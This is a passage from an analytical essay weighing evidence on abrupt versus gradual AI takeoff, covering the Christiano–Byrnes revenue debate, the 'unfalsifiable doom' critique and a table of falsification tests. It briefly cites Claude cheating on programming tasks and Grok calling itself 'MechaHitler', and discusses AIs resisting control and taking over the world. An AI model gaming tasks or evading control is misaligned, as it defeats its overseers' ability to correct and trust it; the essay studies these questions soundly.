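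Christiano also suggested that cost might be a more robust measure than revenue, especially if large technology companies mostly reinvest what their AI produces. *AI spending is racing toward $1.5T a year* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a large gap between cost and revenue. At $1.5 trillion the factor would be about 7, which would leave 12% for abrupt takeoff. That reduction seems too large, since spending partly measures what investors hope AI will do rather than what it has done. But the spending is awkward for Yudkowsky, who said in 2021 that his model sounded like it more or less ruled out AI research spending growing into the trillions. Some of the money pays for serving customers rather than for research, so his forecast hasn't clearly failed yet.

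### Byrnes's reply and Christiano's answer

Byrnes objected that Christiano had made up a prediction for him. Byrnes expected a fast takeoff, but not from language models, so his theory implied nothing about their revenue. Christiano had recognized this, but then assumed that each factor of ten in revenue was equally likely, which Byrnes considered an invalid step.

Byrnes compared his theory to the law of conservation of energy, which doesn't predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. It would be wrong to say that the law implicitly predicts a half-life anywhere from a femtosecond to the lifetime of the universe, and then to count the true value as evidence against it. A physicist who needed the half-life would work it out from other knowledge. Likewise, Byrnes would forecast chatbot revenue from what the models can do and how large their markets are.

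Christiano answered that Byrnes could hold any view of AGI without predicting anything about chatbots, but could not hold a view about takeoff without doing so. If chatbots and their successors transformed the world before AGI arrived, that would be a gradual takeoff, and AGI in Byrnes's sense would matter much less for reducing the risk. So anyone who expects an abrupt takeoff also expects the impact of earlier AI to stay below some level, perhaps $10 trillion a year. Byrnes's doubt might all lie between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, in which case no progress so far would be evidence against his view. Christiano asked on what principle Byrnes could accept an impact of $1 trillion but rule out one of $10 trillion.

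Byrnes suggested that language models might level off at about the importance of the internet, the automobile or the printing press, which would be enormous by ordinary standards but wouldn't change how people should prepare for AGI. He also thought the first few billion dollars of AI revenue had never been in doubt, since translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry and tourists had been using a bad translation program since the 1990s. Christiano's theory predicted that AI would earn over $1 billion, which was obvious in advance, and that it would earn over $100 trillion, which was controversial. Byrnes thought only the second prediction should count much in the theory's favor.

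Christiano disputed that the early successes were obvious. He saw no way to know in advance that a program trained to imitate text would learn to handle customer support, write marketing copy or help software engineers. The line between what such a program can and can't do could have fallen in many places, so he needed a broad probability distribution over them.

Byrnes is right that the equal chances are Christiano's assumption, and Christiano never showed that any proponent held it. But the comparison with physics fails, because conservation of energy is compatible with any half-life, while an abrupt takeoff, in the sense of a discontinuity in impact, is incompatible with $50 trillion a year in chatbot revenue. The theory therefore sets an upper limit on revenue, but no lower limit.

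Byrnes agreed that anyone surprised by what language models can do, himself included, should change their mind. After doing so, he didn't see what more he could learn from their revenue. Models earn more largely because they can do more, so multiplying a factor of 3 for revenue by another factor for test scores would be double counting.

### Two versions of abrupt takeoff

To include Byrnes's reply in the calculation, suppose half of someone's belief in abrupt takeoff rests on the idea that language models themselves will take off, at some revenue on Christiano's scale. The other half rests on the detour reading, in which a different kind of AI takes off at a time unrelated to language model revenue. Suppose also that the detour reading predicts revenue as well as the gradual view does.

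| | Belief before | Chance of reaching $100 billion | Before × chance | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual takeoff | 50% | 1 | 50 | 60% |
| Abrupt, through language models | 25% | 1/3 | 8.3 | 10% |
| Abrupt, with language models as a detour | 25% | 1 | 25 | 30% |

Total belief in abrupt takeoff falls from 50% to 40%, so its odds fall by a factor of 1.5 instead of 3. The detour reading's share of that belief grows from half to three quarters. Its own probability rises from 25% to 30%, without any new evidence about brain-like AI, because a competing explanation predicted gradual progress poorly.

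So a proponent who talks more about the detour reading after the success of chatbots isn't necessarily making excuses. If they held both versions beforehand, and the evidence hurt one of them, then most of their remaining belief *should* rest on the other. From outside this looks the same as inventing a new story to save an old conclusion, and the difference is how much belief the detour version had before the evidence came in:

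| Detour share of belief in abrupt takeoff, before | Factor in favor of gradual at $100 billion | Belief in abrupt takeoff, starting from 50% | Detour share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 25% | 0% |
| 5% | 2.7 | 27% | 14% |
| 25% | 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 40% | 75% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% | 100% |

For someone who had hardly considered the detour reading, it barely reduces how far gradual progress should lower belief in abrupt takeoff. Byrnes is near the bottom of the table because he already held that reading firmly when revenue was about $1 billion. Yudkowsky is harder to place. In 2021 he doubted that a much larger GPT-3 would reach human level, which suggests he gave the detour reading a fairly large share of his belief. But in March 2023 he was no longer willing to say that GPT-6 wouldn't end the world. Some of his belief in abrupt takeoff then rested on language models again,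 and revenue counts against that part.

### What the reinterpretation costs

The remaining 40% belief in abrupt takeoff is more fragile than the original 50%, because three quarters of it now depends on the claim that language models are a detour from the path to superintelligence. Suppose language models do something that is twice as likely if they are on the path as if they are a detour. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might be such an event, though the factor of two is only illustrative. Belief in abrupt takeoff would then fall from 40% to 29%. The same event would not have changed Christiano's original figure of 25%, because without the detour interpretation both sides think language models are on the path.

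A proponent who relies on the detour reading also loses some favorable evidence. METR's estimate that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic makes a runaway more plausible, but a runaway among language models, which accounts for only 10 of the 40 points. It would be inconsistent to set aside chatbot revenue as irrelevant and then count Anthropic's acceleration as a success for the same theory. (Language models might help to invent brain-like AI, which would make the acceleration relevant again. But their revenue would then be relevant too, because it pays for the research.)

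The detour version also probably predicts revenue less well than the gradual view does. In 2023 Byrnes expected language models to level off while still mainly assisting skilled people, not replacing them. He gave no dollar figure for that level. If he had thought it equally likely to fall between $10 billion and $100 billion, between $100 billion and $1 trillion, or between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, his version would have given revenue a two-thirds chance of reaching $100 billion. Belief in abrupt takeoff would then end up at 33%.

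Christiano would lower belief in abrupt takeoff further. He thought the growth in revenue and investment, and the signs that deep learning could automate real mental work, were practically certain if large models were going to transform the world. If the models weren't, he gave these developments about a 25% chance, which he called generous. His confidence that scaling up deep learning would soon be transformative had risen from 25% to 50%. If his estimate applies to the detour version, belief in abrupt takeoff falls to 23%, slightly lower than if nobody had mentioned a detour.

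The result therefore depends mostly on how much revenue someone who thought language models were a dead end should have expected them to earn. Byrnes thought $1 billion a year was surprisingly *low*, since the information technology industry was worth more than $1 trillion. Today's revenue is more than a tenth of the industry figure he gave, so his point would be harder to argue now. An observer whose estimate for the detour version falls between Byrnes's and Christiano's will end up at around 30%.

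### Different priors and ranges

The starting belief, or prior, matters more than any of this, so two people who agree completely about the evidence can still disagree about abrupt takeoff. At $100 billion, Christiano's factor of 3 lowers a 99% belief to 97%, a 90% belief to 75%, and a 10% belief to under 4%.

One participant in the exchange defended Yudkowsky by saying that he distinguishes a weak kind of thinking from a strong kind that leads to general intelligence. On this account, revenue shows how much weak thinking can earn, which he had never claimed to know for certain, but hardly bears on whether the distinction is real. Even if he lowered his belief in abrupt takeoff by a factor of 4, it would remain his leading hypothesis, so he could change his mind by the right amount and still sound exactly the same.

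Christiano replied that a factor of two is about as much evidence as anyone usually gets on messy questions. Ten such factors reduce a belief from 99.9% to 50%, so a person can't keep ignoring a couple of them every few years. He also distrusted the division between kinds of thinking, because he had seen only vague descriptions of it and wanted a list of tasks that the weak kind can't do. He wanted proponents to acknowledge the evidence, whatever their final opinion. That seems fair, because a proponent who moves from 90% to 75% has made a real concession, and readers can learn from it only if the proponent says so.

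The revenue range matters about as much as the division into two versions. Christiano was willing to raise the top of the range to $100 trillion, and Byrnes's point about translation is a reason to raise the bottom. The next table again omits the detour reading.

| Revenue at which abrupt takeoff could begin | Factor in favor of gradual at $100 billion | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
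| $10 million to $1 trillion | 5 | 17% | 64% |
| $10 million to $10 trillion | 3 | 25% | 75% |
| $10 million to $100 trillion | 2.3 | 30% | 79% |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 2 | 33% | 82% |
| $10 billion to $10 trillion | 1.5 | 40% | 86% |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 1 | 50% | 90% |

The last row is the position Christiano challenged Byrnes to justify. On this position, gradual progress so far does not lower belief in abrupt takeoff, but the whole reduction would come during the next two factors of ten.

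A more basic assumption is that the risk of takeoff rises with revenue rather than with time. Another participant understood Yudkowsky to think that AGI could arrive in any year, however fast the revenue of weaker systems was growing. Suppose an abrupt takeoff has a 10% chance of starting each year. The chance of getting from 2023 to 2026 without one was then 0.9³, or 73%. Its absence is evidence against abrupt takeoff by a factor of only 1.4, which lowers belief in it from 50% to 42%, even though revenue grew about a hundredfold. The faster AI companies grow, the less each tenfold increase in revenue counts against this view.

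Christiano thought the most realistic way to expect an abrupt takeoff without predicting anything about existing systems was to believe that AGI was coming very soon and that earlier AI couldn't grow fast enough to matter before then. The first belief looks more plausible than it did in 2023, but the second looks less plausible, since large models went from about $1 billion a year to more than $100 billion within a few years.

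The same participant pointed out that the absence of a takeoff so far also supports the view that AGI is impossible. Suppose someone gives 45% each to abrupt and gradual takeoff and 10% to no takeoff, with no limit on what AI could earn without one. Once AI earnings reach $100 billion, these become 21%, 64% and 14%, so some of the probability that abrupt takeoff loses goes to no takeoff.

Gradual progress should probably lower belief in abrupt takeoff by a factor of 1.5 to 2 for someone who took the detour reading seriously before chatbots succeeded, and by a factor closer to 3 for someone who expected any powerful AI to take off quickly. Both reductions are too large to ignore, but neither is large enough to turn a confident proponent into a skeptic.

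### A takeoff at a few hundred billion dollars

Christiano's scale could soon support abrupt takeoff instead. In November 2026 he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold over the past year. If Anthropic and OpenAI together matched that growth over the next year, their annual revenue would reach about $1.6 trillion. They probably won't, because Anthropic's growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third and OpenAI's has stalled. Superintelligence in 2027 would therefore arrive before AI had earned close to tens of trillions of dollars, well inside the range that Christiano assigned to abrupt takeoff in 2023.

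Anyone who shares his forecast and doesn't expect a slowdown should give abrupt takeoff in this sense a probability of at least a third, whatever past revenue figures imply. Such a takeoff could still be continuous in ability, with each model only somewhat better than the last. But it would refute the prediction that weaker AI transforms the economy first, and the factor of 3 that gradualists had gained as revenue grew toward $100 billion would no longer matter.

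## The charge that these views cannot be tested

Christiano had to guess what believers in abrupt takeoff would have forecast for AI revenue before he could calculate how far gradual progress should lower confidence in their view. Other critics object to having to guess. They complain that the best-known proponents rarely predict what will happen before the end, so hardly anything that happens before then can prove them wrong.

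In 2024, after MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy aimed at shutting down AI development, Matthew Barnett wrote that MIRI researchers rarely make novel predictions about the period before doom, which makes their theories "appear unfalsifiable". If a model of the world justifies great confidence that AI will kill everyone, he argued, people who hold it should be able to use it to predict earlier events. Barnett put the chance of extinction from AI this century below 20%, while he understood several people at MIRI to put it above 80% unless the whole world paused AI development.

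*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) extended the complaint to the whole method of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three were running Mechanize, a company that works to automate labor, and they open the essay by noting that critics say this work will destroy the world. They have an obvious interest in the critics being wrong, but that does not affect whether their argument is sound.

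Barnett and colleagues think a theory about how training shapes an AI's goals should predict something about existing AIs. They don't ask for an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee that language models would be so easy to make friendly, and afterward they said their theories had always been compatible with this. Either they reinterpreted their old claims or the claims had been vague all along. Barnett and colleagues argue that in both cases the theory explains data only after the fact. They compare the theory to theology because it consists of long chains of reasoning about ultrapowerful beings that don't exist.

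Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its goals, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings in cookies might also be planning to poison everyone, but that nobody believes this without specific evidence. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people know from experience that hardly any coworkers are poisoners, and they have no such experience with superintelligent AI.

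The two sides even cite the same incidents as evidence. The book's online supplement lists cases such as Claude cheating on programming tasks and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and presents them as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues consider these distinctly human behaviors. S.K., a commenter who responded to the essay, replies that GPT-4o's obsession with spirals is alien enough. Unless someone specifies in advance what an alien drive would look like, both sides will be able to cite the next incident as support too.

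The essay is mostly about AI's goals, but its charge also applies to takeoff. It combines four complaints, which need different answers:

- *No predictions:* proponents don't say what will happen.
- *Predictions only about the end:* they do say, but nobody can check until it is too late.
- *Reinterpretation:* after each surprise, they say that their theory allowed for it.
- *Excessive confidence:* they are surer than their evidence permits.

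### The few predictions they made

Taken literally, the first complaint is false. Yudkowsky suspected in 2021 that AI without the core of general intelligence would get stuck below the level of a village idiot, and that prediction has held up badly. Another of his remarks, from the same conversation with Ngo, has held up better. Ngo said it was hard to make neural networks use more computing power while running. Yudkowsky answered that designs with this weakness were liable to need better replacements, plausibly before general intelligence became practical. Reasoning models, which do better when they use more computing power to answer, appeared three years later.

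Some early claims came true but could hardly have failed. One commenter extracted seven predictions from MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, including that an AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis. An AI has now done so with a mathematician's help, but the prediction had no date, so another century without such a proof wouldn't have refuted it.

Yudkowsky had a reason to keep some predictions to himself. He told Ngo that he had specific ideas about how to reach AGI other than by stacking more layers. In his view, publishing them would be a disservice to the world if they were true, and any argument based on them would be unsound if they were false. This is consistent with his fears, but outsiders can't give him credit for ideas they haven't seen. He could have published dated forecasts of results without explaining how anyone would achieve them.

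Attempts to agree on a test mostly failed. Ngo asked what share of people could learn to answer economics questions better than GPT-3 after a month with a textbook. Yudkowsky shrugged, then objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned from textbooks, so a fairer test would have a person read a thousand Reddit arguments about inflation and practice writing more of them. One person quoted in Bensinger's online comments was frustrated that an attempt to set up a bet with Soares had failed. Christiano and Yudkowsky did bet on the mathematics olympiad, but the same person thought that bet had little to do with the risk of extinction.

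### When only the end is predictable

Yudkowsky usually answers that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. Barnett called this a cop-out, since forecasts normally get less accurate over longer periods.

His readers offered counterexamples. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is

(1/2)⁶⁰ ≈ 1 in a billion billion.

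Endpoints can be much more predictable than paths, but predicting them takes evidence. Physicists know a radioactive isotope's half-life, for example, because they have watched enormous numbers of similar atoms decay. Barnett made this point about chemical reactions, where theory and experiment both give strong reasons to expect a particular final state. He had seen no comparable reason to expect one after AGI.

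Another reader thought that a forecaster who knows the endpoint should usually know something about the path. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky beforehand, and climate forecasts for 2100 come with forecasts for 2040 and 2070.

A claim about the future can still be true when nobody can test it yet. One of Barnett's critics gave the example of Leonardo da Vinci, who reasoned that people would be able to fly because birds can, long before anyone could build a working aircraft. Barnett accepted this kind of argument for the claim that superintelligence is possible, but not for the far more specific claim that the chance of doom this century is more than 80%.

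Soares answered the charge in 2022, in a note to his essay on the sharp left turn. He wrote that if a language model learned to answer moral questions as well as it answers other questions, he would conclude almost nothing about the difficulty of alignment. He recorded this partly so he could point to it when people later demanded that he change his mind. He also expected AIs to do better on various measures of alignment before the turn, which would create a false sense of security.

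He also said he might change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined his model, or if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. But he didn't name the thresholds, and only hoped to recognize them when he saw them. Full superintelligence without a sharp left turn would certainly convince him, but too late to be useful. He thought most of the advance evidence was already in, so he admitted that skeptics were liable to stay skeptical until it was too late, which he said he didn't find convenient.

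Soares deserves credit for ruling out some evidence in advance, but the weak part of his answer is that he didn't name his thresholds. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have been a natural one to name in 2022. Because he named none, nobody can say whether he should now be less confident.

A proponent also cannot claim that existing AI is no evidence either way and then grow more worried because of it. If someone is 80% sure of a claim and would become 85% sure after an event with a 50% chance of happening, they must drop to 75% if it doesn't happen, because the two possible results have to average 80%. GPT-4 made Yudkowsky less willing to rule out that a later model would end the world, so a disappointing GPT-4 should have made him more willing to rule it out. In that sense, his view of language models was testable whether or not he stated it.

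### Testable compared with what

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks people misuse the word "unfalsifiable". In a reply to Barnett, he argued that a theory can be tested only against a rival. If two theories make the same predictions until a certain date, neither can be tested against the other before then, so it makes no sense to criticize only one of them for this.

He illustrated this elsewhere with a cartoon of a dog in a burning room. Someone who says the fire will grow and kill the dog has made a prediction that can be tested against the view that the fire will go out. But if someone else expects the fire to grow and the dog to survive, the two views can't be tested against each other until the end. Kokotajlo thought people worried about AI had been right, and those who doubted that AGI would come in their lifetimes had been wrong. He was frustrated that some skeptics then accepted AGI and called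 the remaining disagreement unfalsifiable.

Kokotajlo's argument is a good defense against the claim that abrupt takeoff is untestable in principle. Yudkowsky and Christiano expected nearly the same things until close to the end, so the early years could provide little evidence for one view over the other. Christiano still made more of the forecasts, though, and the argument doesn't justify that difference.

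One commenter objected that a claim and its denial aren't always equally testable. If Jesus returned tomorrow, that would refute the claim that he never will, but no single day without a return refutes the claim that he will. Kokotajlo answered that each such day is still slight evidence against it. He is right if the believer gives some probability to a return on each day, but without such probabilities critics can't calculate how much each day counts against the claim.

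The word "unfalsifiable" also obscures the fact that a vague forecast can lose to a more specific one. Suppose a result could fall into any of ten ranges. A vague forecaster gives each range 10%, while a bolder one gives 50% to a single range and divides the rest equally among the other nine. If the bold forecaster's range comes up, the evidence favors that forecaster by a factor of 5. If another range comes up, it favors the vague forecaster by a factor of 1.8. Results therefore never strongly contradict vague forecasters, but these forecasters still lose to rivals who make specific predictions and turn out to be right. Some of Yudkowsky's losses to Christiano are of this kind.

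Kokotajlo asked whether Barnett would make the same complaints about him. Barnett said no, because Kokotajlo had repeatedly made detailed predictions about the next several years. Kokotajlo considers his views similar to MIRI's but less extreme, so people can hold views close to MIRI's and still make testable forecasts. He thought MIRI was better than the average intellectual at making specific predictions and seeking bets, but not as good as some others who worry about AI.

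### How much confidence the evidence allows

Barnett starts from a low probability of doom because technological progress has mostly turned out well. Moving from 1% to 95% would take evidence that favors doom by a factor of almost 1,900, or about eleven independent factors of two. Christiano thought evidence on messy questions rarely provides more than one factor of two at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the low starting point. They think most goals a superintelligence might have would lead to human extinction, so they see survival as the outcome that needs special evidence. Tests on existing AI can't easily settle a disagreement about starting probabilities.

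Lawfare says their book's thesis depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI. If the pessimistic answer to each question independently has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only about 51%. One of Barnett's readers thought Soares had several separate routes to doom in mind, in which case this multiplication would understate the risk, but the reader didn't know what those routes were.

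*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* agrees with Barnett and colleagues that the predictions are credible only if they follow from a theory that evidence supports. Pessimists give very different arguments, but its author considers that normal in such a young field and doesn't dismiss the risk because of it. The author is still wary of assigning doom a high probability. That seems right, and it also applies to abrupt takeoff, since we shouldn't be nearly certain of an untested theory even though the lack of tests is a poor reason to call it false.

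### Reinterpretations that could have failed

There can be good reasons to change a theory after a surprise. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observation, but he accepted adding an assumption to rescue a theory if it made the theory easier to test. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that researchers normally protect a theory's core and adjust the assumptions around it. He called their work progressive if the adjustments predict new facts and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if the adjustments only explain facts already known.

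Astronomers twice defended Newton's theory of gravity in this way, and both proposals were respectable because observations could prove them wrong. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, they proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to the predicted position. They also proposed a planet called Vulcan to explain Mercury's departures from its calculated orbit, but Vulcan doesn't exist.

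Yudkowsky's defense of his old argument about self-improvement does poorly by this standard. In another conversation, he and Ngo discussed why AI had advanced so far without self-improvement. Yudkowsky said his argument hadn't been false, and that researchers had found a more boring route to powerful AI first, by "throwing 10,000 TPUs at something" (TPUs are Google's AI chips). He said he had always meant self-improvement to explain how AI would get far beyond human level, not how it would reach that level. Ngo replied that the argument assumed, without saying so, that nothing else would make self-improvement much less relevant, and that this assumption made the argument incorrect. Yudkowsky agreed, and said he had learned to state such assumptions out loud.

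His explanation is plausible, but it implied nothing new about the following years. He usefully conceded that if he was wrong about other things, he might well be wrong in a similar way. Some other development could also make his current picture of takeoff less relevant.

The threshold argument is slightly easier to test, because one can look for sudden kinks in AI's error graphs. But Yudkowsky forecast none for the first three years, so their absence counted little against his view. The before-and-after argument may still be true, but it is compatible with any takeoff speed, so arguing that AI is dangerous even without an abrupt takeoff makes the case for danger harder to test.

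Among the reinterpretations that keep a very abrupt takeoff, Byrnes's detour reading best answers this charge. It implies that language models can't master a new field from notes alone and will never build a billion-dollar company without human help. People who expect language models to become superintelligent predict the opposite, so these predictions distinguish the two views. After the Riemann proof, Byrnes could say that language models are limited by human concepts rather than human knowledge, but this revision would be progressive only if he specified what would count as a new concept.

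The longer takeoffs in *AI 2027* and its successors are the easiest to test because Kokotajlo and his colleagues gave dates and graded their own predictions. But these takeoffs differ from the one Yudkowsky described in 2008.

### The same test for gradualists

Hanson has also rescued his views after the fact. In 2008 he admired Cyc, a hand-written database. When it still didn't learn fast by 2011, he suggested that it might need more content, different content or another format, a suggestion nobody could have refuted. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* describes a similar exchange about AlphaGo Zero, which learned to play Go at a superhuman level in 2017 without studying human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence against Hanson's claim that AI would need the knowledge people had accumulated. Hanson considered it very weak evidence, because his view had always allowed narrow tools to advance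 quickly without that knowledge.

Hanson's distinction looks better now than it did then, since the first AIs with broad abilities learned from an enormous amount of human writing. But he also made a testable prediction that failed, which was that AIs able to use Cyc would arrive well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing.

To avoid such mistakes, Hanson wanted to rely only on ideas that had already made successful predictions, because people can't tell a real explanation of the past from one they have fitted to it afterward. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that this rule worked fairly well. Hanson's forecasts from ordinary economics did better than Yudkowsky's from human evolution.

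Christiano's view is easier to test than either of theirs. His forecast about world output is precise and could prove wrong as early as next year. The looser claim that AI progress is "smooth" is much harder to refute, because a gradualist who chooses the curve or the measure afterward can count almost any jump as smooth.

Barnett and colleagues have a similar problem. They expect a long period in which AIs can sometimes resist control but can't take over the world, and they expect developers to find and fix problems during that time. The clearest refutation would be a successful takeover without useful warnings, which might leave nobody to evaluate the forecast. But others can check their claim that language models became much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5.

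### What would count against each view

A reader of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* distinguished forecasters from astrologers, whose skill is writing things that people will later read as correct predictions. The reader suggested that a prediction may have been astrology if people still argue about whether it came true after its date has passed. The best protection is to agree on the tests beforehand. Several of the people below never gave a threshold, so the three- and five-year periods and the choice of scientific fields are only suggestions.

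| View | What would count against it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: a runaway starts no later than when AIs are better than people at building AI | AIs do nearly all AI research for three years, but progress stays within a few times its old pace | Too early to test. AI seems to make progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast |
| Soares: abilities leap far beyond training, and good conduct doesn't follow | AI matches top scientists in biology, physics and engineering with no leap, and still accepts shutdown | Too early to test |
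| Byrnes: language models are a detour | A language model builds a billion-dollar company without human help, or does original work in a field it knows only from notes | Neither has happened. The Riemann proof is weak evidence against him |
| Byrnes: one graphics card is enough for superintelligence | Superintelligence arrives, and five years of further work can't fit it on a few chips | Too early to test |
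| Kokotajlo and Lifland: about a year from superhuman coder to superintelligence | Five years pass after the first superhuman coder without superintelligence | Kokotajlo's group expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |
| Christiano: weaker AI transforms the economy first | Superintelligence arrives before world output has doubled over four years | Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, barring a slowdown |
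| Hanson: many competitors share the gains | One project makes more progress than all its rivals combined | The leading companies are months apart |
| Erdil: a software-only singularity is unlikely soon | AIs achieve about ten years of progress in six months on a fixed pool of chips | Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance within three years |
| Barnett and colleagues: developers can make AI safe by fixing problems as they appear | Successive models become harder to control even though developers keep fixing them | They cite steady improvement up to GPT-5 |
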